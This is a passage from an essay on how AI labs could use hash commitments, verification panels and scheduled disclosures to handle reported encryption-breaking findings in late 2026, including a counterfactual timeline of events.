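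The hash of Anthropic's paper title, posted in November, was a failed attempt at this. According to the Turkish report *Anthropic makalesi kripto dünyasını ikiye böldü*, Hoskinson posted it so he could later prove he had known the title in advance, but The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) credits the hash to Kobeissi. The next morning a security researcher, Michael Debono, posted a 16-word title whose hash matched, and The Block reproduced the match.

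Aaronson said that the researcher had used AI models to guess the title. Nobody had broken the hash function. As a made-up example, suppose a guesser knows the subject and has narrowed each of ten uncertain words to eight candidates. That leaves 8^10, or about 1.1 billion, possible titles, which a computer trying a billion a second could check in about a second.

The remedy is to add random data to the text before hashing it. With 256 random bits, a guesser who already had the right title would still have 2^256 possibilities to try, which would take more than 10^60 years at the same speed. The random bits have to stay secret until the reveal. Mowshowitz calls the November hash "unsalted", but a salt like the ones websites add to stored passwords would not be enough, because it is usually stored beside the hash, and a guesser who can read it can include it in every guess.

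Adding random data matters most when the sealed fact is short. If a lab sealed only the date of a discovery made in the past year, anyone could find that date by hashing each of the 365 possibilities.

AI's progress in mathematics probably doesn't threaten this technique much. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, Schneier (2026) argues that hash functions are harder to break than public-key systems such as RSA, because they depend less on elegant mathematics and more on what one codebreaker called "muddle".

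A dishonest lab can still abuse seals. It could publish one seal over "RSA is weak" and another over "RSA is sound", then open whichever suited it. It could write a false date inside, since a seal published on 5 December proves only that the text existed by then. Or it could never open the seal, and an agency that also wanted secrecy wouldn't object. To guard against this, each lab could publish one numbered seal a week, starting before it has anything to hide, and deposit the text and random bits with a court. A weekly routine would also prevent seals from starting rumours, because one would appear whether or not the lab had found anything.

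For some attacks, a test can show that a finding is real, which a seal can't do. The panel generates a new key, and if the lab returns the secret half, the panel has proof that the attack works without seeing the method. This works for what Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, called full attacks, which recover keys in a few hours. If a finding only brings an infeasible attack somewhat closer to feasible, the panel would have to read the mathematics instead. A computer-checked proof would help, but Green warns that human experts still have to confirm that the theorem matches the lab's claim.

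### December 2026 under a different set of rules

A reasonable combination for the encryption findings would have been weekly seals, a cleared panel to certify public summaries, separate deadlines for separate facts, and a rule that the inspector general and the committees receive written copies of every official request. The panel would have included one public-interest delegate. The table shows how events might have gone with these measures in place.

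| Date | What happened | What the combination would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed | The labs find the weaknesses and report them to the US government | Each lab's weekly seal records the date, the affected systems and the method separately. The panel gets the report when the NSA does. |
| Reportedly before 25 November | The NSA asks the labs to pause their cryptography research | The request is in writing, with its reasons, scope and end date. The labs' cleared staff can answer it, and the inspector general and committees have copies. |
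| 25 to 29 November | Rumours about RSA and bitcoin spread | The panel's regular note says that the lattice paper doesn't affect either, and adds a sentence that appears in every note: it covers only the work it names. |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the lattice papers and says "the results" have no practical consequences today | The same sentence accompanies the papers. |
| 2 December | The NSA and the joint statement warn of other discoveries | A certified summary names the affected systems, says what "immediate" and "widespread" mean, and gives the date of the next update. |
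| 3 December | NIST posts a statement that is hard to find. The British agency calls the discovery valid. | NIST puts the summary on its home page. The British agency says whether its own staff repeated the work. |
| 5 December | The labs say they reported "promptly" | The panel says how many days passed between discovery and report, without giving the dates. |
| 2 March 2027 | | Ninety days after the warning, the labs open the seals on the dates or publish their reasons for waiting. |

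The sentence that appears in every note is there to prevent the problem Anthropic had, when readers took a true reassurance about one paper as an all-clear for everything. The panel has to include it every time, even when it has no other case, because otherwise including it would signal that there is one. A fixed schedule also spares people from answering each rumour separately, since after they have denied a few, the first one that nobody denies looks true. On 4 December, according to Mowshowitz's timeline, Martin Shkreli trolled the internet with a claimed proof that ordinary computers can match quantum ones, and OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny it.

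Naming the affected systems on 2 December is the most debatable entry, because it would have told attackers where to look. But according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA's guidance was that operators should find and remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites, and Cloudflare's chief executive was telling people to assume the worst about RSA and elliptic curves. A capable attacker could have worked from those hints. Organisations without specialists, such as the small hospital in Eurasia Review's example, were the ones left guessing. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' advice that businesses should move to new algorithms quickly, although there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That advice was sensible, but it didn't identify which system to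 replace first. If the panel thought naming the systems was too dangerous, it could say so and set a date for reconsidering.

Readers would still have to take much on trust. They would see the panel's signature under "no immediate threat" but not the calculation. The claim that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected would still depend on failed searches. The panel could read the records of what the models had tried, but it couldn't know what a better model might find a month later. OpenAI and Anthropic also warn that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and a foreign lab would have no obligation to seal or report anything.

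An American lab could also break the rules by leaving a finding out of its seals and its reports. The omission would not be visible, and only an employee would be likely to expose it. The same is true of the NSA. If its mathematicians had found these weaknesses years ago and kept them for spying, the inspector general and a few legislators might know, but the law would forbid them to tell anyone.
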